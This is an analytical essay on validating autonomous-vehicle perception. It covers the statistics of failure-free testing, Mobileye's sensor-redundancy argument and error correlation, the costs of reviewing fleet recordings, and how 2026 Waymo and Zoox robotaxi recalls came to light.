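| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The rule of three gives almost the same answer for the rarest new category. A 95% chance of seeing something that occurs in 1 in 100,000 scenes requires about 300,000 scenes, however many other categories there are. The number of categories matters in the top row because some of the 128 existing categories are rarer than 1 in 1,000. Two figures in the bottom row are slightly below the theoretical minimum, and Roßberg and colleagues describe the results as approximate because they had to limit the number of simulations.

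Their dataset has 14,058 scenes, which by this test is enough to reveal a new category with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 if there are 64 categories, but too few for every other case in the table. Even that result does not apply directly to motorway driving, because they balanced the data so that lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and staying in lane were about equally common. On a real motorway, most cars stay in lane most of the time.

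The scenes also contain only the movements of vehicles as seen from above. A reflective car and a dull one belong to the same category if they move in the same way, although a perception system might detect only one of them. To find perception failures with this method, engineers would have to include lighting, weather, surfaces and hidden objects in the categories, and would then need far more data.

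Recordings from the test car can also be incomplete. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) distinguishes coverage, which is whether the data include every relevant aspect of the driving conditions, from completeness, which is whether details are missing, such as the paths of some road users. If developers build their list of scenarios from the perception system's own output, a pedestrian the system never reports will be missing from the scene, and the program may count that scene as another example of an empty pavement.

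## How much data proof would take, and whether redundancy reduces it

A perception system can fail in fewer than one clip in 1,000 and still be far more dangerous than a human driver, since Germans drive hundreds of millions of kilometres per road death. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much annotation developers would need to show that a perception system does better than human drivers, if they assume nothing about how it works. They then examined whether redundancy, in which several subsystems look for the same dangers, could reduce that amount.

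### From deaths per kilometre to labelled frames

In 2019, 4.0 people died for every billion kilometres driven in Germany, or one per 250 million km. A car records many nearly identical frames over that distance, so in the best case annotators label only one frame every 10 m, which leaves 25 billion. By the rule of three, a test without a failure has to cover about three times that distance to be convincing at 95% confidence. Gottschalk and colleagues also require the car to be ten times as safe as a human driver. They allow perception errors only half of the remaining risk, because other failures kill people too. The total is

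25 billion × 3 × 10 × 2 = 1.5 trillion frames.

If a frame takes five minutes to label and annotators earn Germany's 2019 minimum wage of €9.19 an hour, each frame costs about €0.77 and the whole test costs €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's gross domestic product at the time. The work would occupy 78 million people for a year at 1,600 hours each.

The worst case uses a stricter value for every factor:

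| Factor | Best case | Worst case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per death | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | Statistics for the first figure, assumption for the second |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m | Assumption |
| Length of a failure-free test | × 3.0 (95% confidence) | × 9.2 (99.99% confidence) | Calculation |
| Safety compared with human drivers | × 10 | × 100 | Assumption |
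| Perception's share of the permitted risk | 1/2 | 1/10 | Assumption |
| Frames to label | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion | |
| Cost per frame | €0.77 | €22.50 | Minimum wage and a published labelling time, otherwise assumption |
| Total cost | €1.16 trillion | €518,000 trillion | |

The paper's text gives the worst-case cost as 51,800 trillion euros, but its table gives 518,000 trillion. The table is right, because 2.30 × 10¹⁶ frames at €22.50 each cost about €5.18 × 10¹⁷.

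The worst case needs about 15,000 times as many frames as the best. The higher confidence level accounts for a factor of three, and the different assumptions account for the remaining factor of 5,000. The exact totals therefore mean little, but even the lowest is unattainable.

Gottschalk and colleagues argue against skipping frames in which nothing seems to be happening, because fatal accidents with driver-assistance systems have begun in situations that a human would have considered harmless. Counting injuries instead of deaths would cut the data needed by a factor of about 127 and the best-case cost to roughly €9 billion. But a low injury rate is good evidence of a low death rate only if the ratio of injuries to deaths is similar for automated cars and human drivers. Automatic labels would also be cheaper, but the offboard model producing them would have to make fewer fatal errors than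 the system under test.

### The same calculation in miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

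The German calculation gives 750 million km if the car has to match human drivers and perception failures may account for all of the permitted risk. This differs from the other result because German roads had fewer deaths per kilometre. If the car must be ten times as safe as human drivers and half the permitted risk is reserved for other causes, the distance rises to 15 billion km.

A failure-free test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, with only a 5% chance of none. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet that does have fatal crashes must drive to show it is safer than human drivers. If its true death rate is 20% below the human rate, it needs 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing the difference, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215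 billion miles. Showing a 20% improvement in reported crashes of all kinds would take only 65 million miles, or three years.

Both calculations assume that nothing was known about the car before the test. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, a critic who helped write a reply to the RAND report objects that nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence in advance. The critic argues that test driving adds to that confidence, but accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

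A million customers who each drive 15,000 km a year cover 15 billion km in one year, and shadow mode can record what their cars' sensors measure. Distance is therefore no longer the main obstacle to proving that perception is reliable, but nobody could afford to annotate those recordings.

### Three subsystems and a majority vote

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who work at the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye, set an even higher standard. They put the probability of a fatal accident with a human driver at one in a million per hour, and they want an automated car to make a safety-critical perception error less than once in a billion hours. Testing this directly would take three billion hours without an error, but they propose a way to meet the standard with far less data.

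Their design has three subsystems, which separate teams could build using different technologies. Each subsystem classifies the current situation as dangerous or not, and the car acts on the majority result. The car therefore misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it.

Let p be the highest probability that any one subsystem misses a danger in an hour of driving. If the subsystems made their errors independently, two of them would both do so with a probability of at most p². To allow for some dependence, the paper introduces a factor c, such that for every pair of subsystems A and B

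P[A and B both miss] ≤ c × P[A misses] × P[B misses].

Independent errors satisfy this with c = 1. In the earlier example of two software versions that missed six of the same pedestrians, c was 75.

Three subsystems form three pairs. The majority misses a danger only if at least one pair does, so the probability is at most 3cp². The same reasoning applies to safety-critical ghosts. Adding the two gives

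P[safety-critical error] ≤ 3cp² + 3cp² = 6cp².

With c = 1, this stays below one in a billion if

p = √(10⁻⁹/6) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁵,

or one error in about 77,000 hours. Each subsystem would then need about 232,000 hours without an error for 95% confidence, which agrees with the paper's "order of 10⁵". That is about 13,000 times less than a direct test. If the recording car carries all the sensors, the same hours can serve for every subsystem.

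The bound is conservative because it counts misses by two sensors in the same hour as a system failure, even though a camera error at 2:10 and a lidar error at 2:30 would never make the majority wrong.

### Mobileye's claim

Mobileye now describes a design with two subsystems, one that uses only cameras and one that uses radar and lidar. It has built development cars that drive on each alone. Ars Technica (2018), in *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars—but there's a problem*, explained that if each subsystem errs less than once in 30,000 hours, both should err together less than once in 30,000 × 30,000 hours, or about a billion hours.

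Mobileye says in *True Redundancy*, an undated web page, that its redundant design needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data. It says a system that merges sensor data before building its description of the road would need hundreds of millions of hours for each software update. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company's estimate for a merged system was millions of hours.

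The lower figure is consistent with the rule of three. After 30,000 hours without an error, the upper limit for each subsystem is one error in 10,000 hours. If the errors are independent, the limit for both subsystems failing at once is one in 100 million hours. The test is not simple, though, because Mobileye defines a perception error as one that inevitably leads to a crash, and a recording of a human driver cannot show directly which errors would have caused one.

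Two subsystems also protect against only one kind of error. If the car brakes whenever either subsystem reports a danger, it misses a danger only when both fail, but a false detection by either makes it brake. With one false detection per 30,000 hours in each, the car would brake for nothing about once in 15,000 hours. Requiring both to agree would make false braking rarer, but the car would then miss a danger whenever either subsystem did. Requiring two of three to agree reduces both kinds of error, which is why the 2017 design needs a third subsystem.

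### What a small correlation does to the saving

The argument depends on c staying small. Gottschalk and colleagues measure dependence with the correlation ρ instead, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if two subsystems always fail together. If both have the same error probability p,

P[both fail] = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p) ≈ p² + ρp.

For rare errors, the correlation ρ is nearly equal to the share of one subsystem's failures in which the other also fails. If ρ is 0.01, the lidar subsystem also fails in about one of every hundred camera failures. The factor c is about 1 + ρ/p, so with an error rate p of one in 77,000 hours, c is nearly 800.

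Putting the correlation into the bound for three subsystems shows how quickly the saving disappears:

| Correlation between errors | Error-free hours needed for each subsystem |
|---|---|
| 0 | 232,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1.8 million |
| 0.001 | 18 million |
| 0.01 | 180 million |
| 0.25 | 4.5 billion |

At a correlation of 0.01, developers still need the hundreds of millions of hours that redundancy was supposed to save. At 0.25, using the bound takes more data than testing the whole system directly.

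Gottschalk and colleagues found the same effect in their best case. Two independent subsystems would reduce the 1.5 trillion frames to 52.2 million, which would cost about €40 million to label. A correlation of 0.01 between the subsystems would raise this to 36.9 billion frames and almost €30 billion. For three independent subsystems they report 1.54 million frames, but they omit the correction for testing several claims at once, which they applied in the two-subsystem case. With the correction, the figure is 2.1 million.

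A second subsystem still makes the car much safer. At a correlation of 0.01, it catches about 99 of every 100 dangers that the first one misses. But the developers cannot rely on that improvement in a safety case until they have shown that the correlation is that low.

### Correlations between separately trained networks

To see how independent neural networks are in practice, Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to classify images from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. The two networks in a pair trained on either the same images or separate sets, and their architectures and methods of setting the initial weights were each either the same or different. The researchers tested each of the eight combinations ten times.

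| | EMNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Same training images | 0.71 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Separate training images | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65–0.66 |

Changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference to the correlation between the networks' errors. Even with separate training images, when one network misread an EMNIST letter, the other misread it too in about 62% of cases. With the same accuracy but independent errors, the figure would have been 10%.

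The researchers also sorted the images into eight equal groups by the networks' combined confidence. In the most confident group, the correlation was 0.99 or 1.0 on both collections. In the least confident group, it was between 0.23 and 0.45. So when both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too. Wrong labels may explain part of this. If an annotator has labelled a clear "g" as a "q", two good networks will both confidently answer "g", and the test will count two simultaneous errors. The researchers did not separate these cases from real errors.

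The team then tried to train the networks to make different errors by penalising each for repeating the other's mistakes. A mild penalty reduced the correlation on EMNIST to about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer from 93.5% to over 94%. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but mainly by making the individual networks worse. Their average accuracy fell from over 91% to roughly 72%.

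Giving the networks different inputs helped more. In a third experiment, five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, to roughly imitate different sensors. The average correlation was about 0.25, and penalizing shared mistakes brought no further gain. At least one of the five networks was right in 97% of cases, while individual networks were right in only 70% to 82%. A correlation of 0.25 would reduce the test data needed by a factor of four at most.

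These are tiny networks that classify uncluttered images, with error rates of about 10% to 34% in the first experiment. A driving subsystem has to find objects in a crowded scene and may make only one dangerous error in thousands of hours. Gottschalk and colleagues accept that their results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar. The experiments show that separate training does not produce independent errors, but they do not establish how much more independent the errors of physically different sensors would be.

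### Whether different sensors fail differently

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues base their case on physics. Radar works well in bad weather but may register an irrelevant metal object as an obstacle, an error a camera is unlikely to make. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect cameras and lidar differently. A camera may miss an object, while lidar may detect a ghost object because its light reflects off particles in the air. The bound treats misses and ghosts separately, so these two errors do not count together as a majority failure. In thick fog, the affected sensors would also make the car slow down, so even an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

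The argument holds for the woman in the dark coat, whom lidar could detect even if a camera failed to separate her from the dark van, but the fog example is less convincing. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) review camera, lidar and radar faults. They report that fog and rain can weaken the laser signal as well as scatter it. A weak signal can make lidar miss an object at the same moment as the camera. Their classification also includes software faults, calibration faults and combinations of several causes. For example, vibration or heat can shift the sensors' positions relative to one another, and a timing error can make their data refer to different moments. Such faults can affect both camera and lidar. The team released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recordings, so developers can test what happens when several sensors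 degrade at once, but they can't use it to measure how often that happens on the road.

Lidar and radar also do not measure the colour of a traffic light. If the camera subsystem reports a red light as green, and the other subsystem has no other way to determine the signal, it cannot catch the error, and multiplying the two error probabilities understates the risk.

The code that merges camera and lidar data can also contain faults, as the analyst Sam Abuelsamid points out in the Ars Technica article. A fault in the program that counts the votes would affect the car even if all three subsystems were right, so that program would have to meet the one-in-a-billion standard alone. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised Mobileye for stating its assumptions openly but doubted that lidar and radar would fail as independently as the argument requires.

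The detections of Cao and colleagues provide a measurement with real sensors. From their miss rates of 39.8% for lidar, 53.6% for the camera and 31.2% for both, the correlation between the misses is

(0.312 − 0.398 × 0.536)/√(0.398 × 0.602 × 0.536 × 0.464) ≈ 0.40.

The same calculation gives about 0.16 for objects within 10 m and about 0.5 for those beyond 50 m.

One of these detectors misses more than half of all objects, so the factor c can't exceed 1.9. This limit makes the measured c of 1.5 look much better than the correlation of 0.40. A value measured at such high error rates is almost no use for estimating c for subsystems that fail once in 77,000 hours.

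The correlation may not carry over to a commercial system either, because most of the misses were ordinary objects that such a system would find. A good system's remaining errors could be more independent if most come from the peculiarities of one sensor, or less independent if most come from scenes that are difficult for every sensor.

### Why low correlation is hard to prove

Looking for errors through disagreements between subsystems may raise the correlation between their failures. Suppose a camera and a lidar subsystem each fail 1,000 times in a million hours, and 10 of these failures coincide. The correlation is about 0.01. Disagreement triggers can reveal the 990 failures that each subsystem makes alone, but not the 10 that they share. If engineers fix 900 of the unshared failures in each subsystem, 100 remain in each, including the 10 shared ones, and the correlation rises to 0.1.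 Each subsystem then fails a tenth as often, but the car overlooks dangers as often as before because the shared failures remain.

Measuring the correlation directly takes about as much data as testing the whole system. Gottschalk and colleagues show this for two subsystems whose errors really are independent. With N test cases, the standard error of a measured correlation is about 1/√N. To benefit fully from redundancy, the developers have to show that the correlation is no larger than the error probability of one subsystem, which is the square root of the tolerated probability for the whole system, p_tol. This requires

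N ≈ z²/p_tol,

where z² is about 3 at 95% confidence. The direct test needs 3/p_tol.

When both subsystems fail at once, the whole system fails, so showing that simultaneous failures are rare means showing that system failures are rare. In the design with three subsystems, the lidar subsystem must fail in no more than one in 77,000 of the camera's failures. To establish this at 95% confidence, developers would have to examine 232,000 camera failures and find none that the lidar shared. At one camera failure every 77,000 hours, that would take 18 billion hours, longer than the direct test.

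A lower safety target would help much more. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) replace their earlier target of a thousandfold improvement with a time between failures at least as long as that of human drivers, together with the elimination of unreasonable risk. If the target is the 2017 figure of one fatal accident in a million hours, two independent subsystems could each miss a danger once in 1,000 hours. With a correlation of 0.01 between their errors, each could miss one only about once in 10,000 hours, which 30,000 hours without an error would establish. Tens of thousands of hours of testing are therefore reasonable for a car that only has to match human drivers, provided that the correlation is known to be that low. Showing that it is would take about three million hours, the same as testing the whole system directly.

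## Cost and coverage as the fleet grows

A fleet that drives more hours encounters rare failures sooner, but it also records more clips in which nothing went wrong. The developer can buy more computers to process the extra clips, but human reviewers can keep up only if it also hires in proportion. In a large fleet, the number of clips that people can watch therefore soon limits how many failures they find.

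### What a flagged clip costs

Let H be the fleet's driving hours per day and q the number of flags per hour. Each clip takes up B gigabytes. The developer pays u per gigabyte to upload it, k per gigabyte to store it, c to run an offboard model on it and w for a person to review it. If people review a share r of the clips, the daily cost is

H × q × (B × (u + k) + c + r × w).

The chip maker NVIDIA, which sells computers for this work, publishes rough guidance on how much data a recording fleet produces. In its example of a large fleet, 50 cars each drive 4,000 hours a year with ten sensors that produce 8 MB images. Before compression, the fleet records 1,728 petabytes (1,728 million gigabytes) a year. Each car records 8.64 terabytes per hour, or 2.4 GB per second, which matches ten cameras taking 30 images a second. NVIDIA assumes that 40% of the material is useful.

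Real fleets may record far less. NVIDIA said in a 2019 presentation that its 30 test cars, each with 12 cameras plus radar and lidar, produced a little over 1 petabyte a month. At 8.64 terabytes per hour, each car would have produced its monthly share in about four hours. Lower resolution, compression and short working days could all explain part of the difference.

Public annotation prices are scarce and old. The range that Gottschalk and colleagues used, €0.77 to €22.50 per frame, starts from Germany's minimum wage in 2019. The NVIDIA presentation gives no price, but it describes 1,500 labellers marking 20 million objects a month, or about 13,000 each. In a 160-hour month, that is about 43 seconds per object.

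The remaining prices in the model are invented. It gives the daily costs below for a fleet that drives 1,000 hours a day and one that drives 100,000. Assuming compression shrinks recordings to a fiftieth of their original size, a 20-second clip takes up about 1 GB.

| Per flagged clip | Small fleet, per day | Large fleet, per day |
|---|---|---|
| One flag per hour | 1,000 clips | 100,000 clips |
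| Upload, $0.05 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Storage for a year, $0.24 | $240 | $24,000 |
| Offboard model, 200 seconds at $2 an hour | $111 | $11,100 |
| Human review, one minute at $20 an hour | $333 | $33,300 |
| Total | $734 | $73,400 |

The last cost covers having someone watch the clip and decide whether the system made an error. Drawing boxes costs far more. At ten frames a second, the clip has 200 frames, so full annotation would cost €154 even at the lowest price per frame. Annotating all of the large fleet's flagged clips would cost more than €15 million a day. It therefore makes sense to have reviewers dismiss most clips after a quick look and to annotate only the rest.

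Triggers save even more on uploads, because one 20-second clip per hour is 1/180 of what a car records. Without triggers, the large fleet would have to upload about 17 PB a day after compression.

### The review bottleneck

Suppose a certain failure occurs once in 100,000 hours of driving, which is every 100 days in the small fleet and every day in the large one. Suppose also that the trigger flags one clip per hour in total, including every occurrence of this failure.

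A team that can review 1,000 clips a day sees every flag from the small fleet, so it catches the one failure that occurs every 100 days. The large fleet flags 100,000 clips a day, and the team can review only 1% of them. If the team picks clips at random, it still finds one failure every 100 days on average, although 100 now occur in that time and the other 99 are in clips nobody reviews.

The developer could hire more reviewers. At a minute per clip, the small fleet keeps about two busy, and the large one would need about 210. Finding the failure once would cost $73,400 with either fleet, but the small fleet would take 100 days, at $734 a day, and the large fleet would take one. The cost rises when the software improves. If the failure becomes ten times as rare and the trigger still flags one clip per hour, finding it once costs $734,000.

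Even a small fleet records too many images to check them all by hand. NVIDIA's *What Is Active Learning?* estimates that 100 cars driving eight hours a day would need more than a million people to label the frames from every camera. If each person works eight hours a day, that is about 10,000 hours of labelling per hour of driving. A car with five cameras taking 30 images a second records 540,000 images an hour, so the estimate allows about 67 seconds per image. The arithmetic is plausible, but nobody would label all 30 of the nearly identical images a camera takes each second.

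Just watching the recordings would also take a large staff. An older NVIDIA estimate assumes 100 cars, each with five cameras and driving 2,080 hours a year, which would produce more than a million hours of video. About 500 people working full time could watch it once at normal speed. In 2019, NVIDIA had 50 labellers for each of its test cars. At the same ratio, a fleet of 4,488 robotaxis, the number in Waymo's latest recalls, would need about 224,000 labellers.

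### Ranking, automatic labelling and deduplication

A developer can make the same 1,000 reviews a day more useful by changing which clips the team receives. The table shows the result of each change in the large fleet, under assumptions explained below.

| Method | Items left for review per day | Share the team can review | Time between failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 100,000 | 1% | 100 days |
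| Better ranking | 100,000 | 1% | 5 days |
| Automatic labelling | about 5,000 | 20% | 5.6 days |
| Deduplication | 10,000 | 10% | 10 days |
| Automatic labelling and deduplication | about 500 | 100% | 1.1 days |

Ranking puts the most suspicious clips first. If the top 1% contains 20% of the failures, as assumed in the table, the team finds 20 times as many as it would by choosing clips at random. With a ranking this good, further fleet growth also starts to increase the number of failures the team finds. Suppose the fleet grows tenfold again, to a million hours and ten failures a day. The team then has time to watch only the top 0.1%, but if those clips still contain 5% of the failures, it finds one every two days. Failures that look ordinary stay at the bottom of the list, where the team would find them only through a random audit.

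In automatic labelling, an offboard model processes all 100,000 clips and removes from the list those where its output agrees with the onboard system's. If it correctly removes 95% of the clips without a failure and wrongly removes 10% of those with one, as assumed in the table, about 5,000 clips and 0.9 failures a day remain. The team sees a fifth of these clips.

*The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (2024) describes a similar division of labour for training data, needed because cars collect data faster than people can annotate it. People label only items that are new to the dataset and likely to influence the model. The current model labels some of the rest, and the others stay unlabelled for now. This saves money in training, but it would be a poor way to search for failures, because the model's labels would repeat its misses.

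Deduplication groups clips that show the same thing. A reflection in one shop window may set off the trigger in every car that passes, but a reviewer needs to see it only once. The table assumes that the 100,000 clips fall into 10,000 groups of 10 and that one review is enough for each group.

Reviewing one clip from each group is risky because the others may differ in ways that matter. Suppose a program groups clips by location, and 300 of them show the same van parked at the kerb. In one, a woman in a dark coat is standing beside it. If the reviewer opens any of the other 299, they will dismiss the whole group. Grouping clips by their contents works better, but the program will still miss the woman if it relies on the perception system's own object list, which doesn't include her. The developer should also keep the size of each group, because a failure rate calculated from the groups alone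 would count 300 occurrences as one.

Together, the two methods leave about 500 groups a day, which take up half of the team's time. The team can spend the other half on randomly chosen clips. The combined figure assumes that deduplication loses no failures, so it is the most optimistic in the table.

### Why a larger fleet needs a lower failure rate

Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, argues in *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* that a failure rate acceptable in a small fleet becomes unacceptable in a large one. He starts from about 3.2 trillion miles driven and 6 million accidents a year in the United States, or one accident per 530,000 miles. At an average of 10 mph, that is roughly one accident per 50,000 hours of driving. He then imagines a fleet of 100,000 robotaxis, enough to serve a few dozen cities, with each car driving five hours a day.

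| Compared with human drivers | Hours between accidents | Accidents in the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Equally safe | 50,000 | 10 a day |
| 10 times as safe | 500,000 | One a day |
| 100 times as safe | 5 million | One every 10 days |
| 1,000 times as safe | 50 million | One every 100 days |

Shashua rounds the last two rows to one week and one quarter, respectively. He concludes that no operator could bear an accident a day, financially or publicly, and that an improvement of at least a thousandfold is needed.

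By the same arithmetic, a pilot project can be reassuring even if its cars are only as safe as human drivers. A hundred such cars, each driving five hours a day, would have one accident every 100 days. An operator that expands from 100 cars to 100,000 has to make the software a thousand times safer to keep accidents as rare as they were in the pilot.

The starting figure is rough. The blog post describes the 6 million as accidents with injuries. In a 2021 talk reported in Spencer's *Intel outlines AV limits of perception* (2021), Shashua calls them crashes, assumes that half are the driver's own fault and uses an average speed of 20 mph. The two changes cancel out, so he again gets 50,000 hours. An accident a day is much easier to accept if the 6 million include minor crashes than if every one injures somebody.

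A passenger's risk on a given trip doesn't depend on how many other robotaxis there are. Shashua accepts that a tenfold improvement in safety across all cars would be a huge achievement for society. His thousandfold target is about what an operator and the public will tolerate, and Mobileye's 2024 safety methodology no longer uses that target.

Fleet size does affect safety, because every car runs the same software and a larger fleet will have more incidents before a fault is fixed. Suppose an update introduces a fault that causes an incident once in 100,000 hours of driving, and the developer takes 30 days to find and fix it. A fleet driving 1,000 hours a day can expect 0.3 incidents before the fix, and a fleet driving 100,000 hours a day can expect 30. To keep the expected number at 0.3, the larger operator would have to fix the fault within about seven hours.

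Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (InsideEVs). If each car drives ten hours a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours would happen about twice a day across the fleet.

### Why hours are not coverage

The calculations so far treat every hour of driving as equally informative, but a car on its hundredth trip down a street mostly records what it recorded on the first 99. Mobileye developed its self-driving car on 160 miles of streets in Jerusalem. A thousand trips around those streets would add up to 160,000 miles but cover the same junctions as one trip.

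Suppose that a city has 100 types of perception failure, each of which occurs on average once in 10,000 hours. The expected number of types that the fleet has met after t hours is

100 × (1 − e^(−t/10,000)).

The fleet meets 63 failure types in the first 10,000 hours, 23 more in the next 10,000 and 9 more in the 10,000 after that. If another city has 40 failure types of its own, equally common, spending the third 10,000 hours there would reveal about 25 of them, nearly three times as many as staying. If the first city also has thousands of much rarer types, the rate of new discoveries there falls more slowly, and additional hours continue to have some value.

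Rare weather also slows the search for failures. If 0.1% of a fleet's 100,000 daily hours are in heavy rain at night, the fleet gets 100 such hours a day. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 of those hours, the fleet needs about 30,000 of them, or 300 days, for a 95% chance of seeing it. Moving the same cars to a city where the share is 2% would cut that to 15 days, as would making the fleet 20 times larger where it is.

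Road works can change a familiar route overnight by closing a lane that was open the day before, and different contractors may place their cones differently. New types of road also bring new types of closure. For example, a fleet that drives only on city streets won't encounter a closed freeway ramp, however many hours it drives. Waymo began running robotaxis on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, and expanded its service area around Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August 2026.

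### Customer cars and robotaxis

Developers can collect data from many customer cars that have few sensors, or from a smaller fleet of their own that has more sensors per car. Tesla's customer cars, which numbered about 400,000 in 2019, rely mainly on cameras. Waymo's robotaxis also carry lidar.

If customers drive one hour a day and robotaxis drive ten, 400,000 customer cars cover about nine times as many hours as 4,488 robotaxis. A failure that occurs once in a million hours then happens about every 2.5 days among the customer cars and every 22 days among the robotaxis. How many of these failures the developer finds also depends on the sensitivity of the triggers, which is the share of failures they flag. With invented sensitivities of 60% for a trigger that compares camera with lidar and 5% for a camera-only trigger, the developer would find one failure every 37 days from the robotaxis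 and one every 50 days from the customer cars. If the camera-only trigger flagged 10%, the customer cars would provide one every 25 days. Nine times as many hours can make up for a trigger that is up to nine times less sensitive, but not for one that never flags the failure, such as a camera-only check for people whom the cameras' software never detects.

Customer cars have better coverage than robotaxis, which stay within a service area, because their owners take them to places like mountain villages, ferry ramps and snowed-in car parks. But a robotaxi returns to a depot, where the operator can copy whole drives, including random samples. A customer's car usually has to send its clips over a home or mobile connection.

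A robotaxi also drives itself, so its recordings show the results of its own decisions and avoid the open-loop problem. For example, robotaxis record views from inside closed motorway lanes, which customer cars driven by people would rarely do, but only after entering those lanes by mistake on public roads.

### How the failures behind the 2026 recalls came to light

In the United States, a manufacturer that identifies a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and remedy it. For robotaxis, the remedy is usually a software update or a limit on where they drive. Because the report includes a chronology, it is one of the few public records of how a failure was discovered, though the manufacturer writes it.

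| Recall | Vehicles | Events described | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded roads | 3,791 | 1 | Planning |
| Waymo, freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 | Perception, planning or both |
| Zoox, heavy smoke | 105 | 1 | Perception |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 | Unclear |
| Waymo, officers' hand signals | 4,488 | 1 | Memory of an earlier instruction |

The vehicle numbers show how many cars had the software, not how many went wrong.

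On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Its perception had worked, so comparing its output with human annotation would have found no error. Waymo restricted driving that day where flooding was likely and decided on a recall four days later. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report. In May it paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, as CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

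The freeway recall involves both perception and planning. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six cars in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, that failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Those were perception failures, but the cause is less clear for seven cars that drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo attributes this to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. A car may therefore have detected the cones and still driven between them.

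The 13 entries occurred on only three days, so they are weaker evidence about the failure rate than 13 separate discoveries would be. They also show how quickly a shared fault recurs. After the Phoenix events, Waymo had restricted freeway driving until it could improve the response to closures, but the cars in the Bay Area entered the construction zone by a different route. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed a software remedy meant to improve both the recognition of construction zones and the priority that the planner gives them.

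The Zoox recall is the clearest case of a perception failure. On 20 June, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, then braked hard while trying to steer away. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) describes the defect as a possible failure to detect the smoke. Firefighters had not yet put out cones, so the car had no other marker of the closure. Zoox states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that it searched for similar events and found none.

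That search covers little driving. If all 105 cars had driven ten hours a day since Zoox released the software on 23 April, they would have covered about 61,000 hours. Even if the search missed nothing, one event in that time gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of one per 11,000 hours to one per 2.4 million hours. At one per 61,000 hours, a fleet of Waymo's size would encounter the same failure every day or two.

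Waymo's closed-lane recall in November followed eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic. Video of that attempt spread widely on social media, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

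In this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody overtakes. Hogan recalls that his first one confused him, but he stayed behind the police. Waymo's car may have located every police vehicle correctly without understanding that together they closed the road. If so, a score based on bounding boxes would show no error, and annotators would have to label the closure itself to reveal the failure. The published accounts of the other closed-lane incidents do not distinguish perception failures from planning failures.

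Waymo filed a separate recall over hand signals on the same day. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. The robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved off and hit another vehicle. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car had followed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer. The system had perceived the signal correctly but stopped following it while it still applied. Waymo finished installing the update on 6 November, six months after the crash.

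All five chronologies start with an event on a public road, and none mentions a trigger or an annotator finding the fault beforehand. The chronology of an earlier recall, over collisions with chains and gates, is similar. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, it began in May 2024, when the regulator opened an evaluation because of incident reports. But recalls are a biased sample, because a failure that developers find in shadow mode and fix before release never leads to one. We therefore cannot tell from these cases what share of failures the methods catch.

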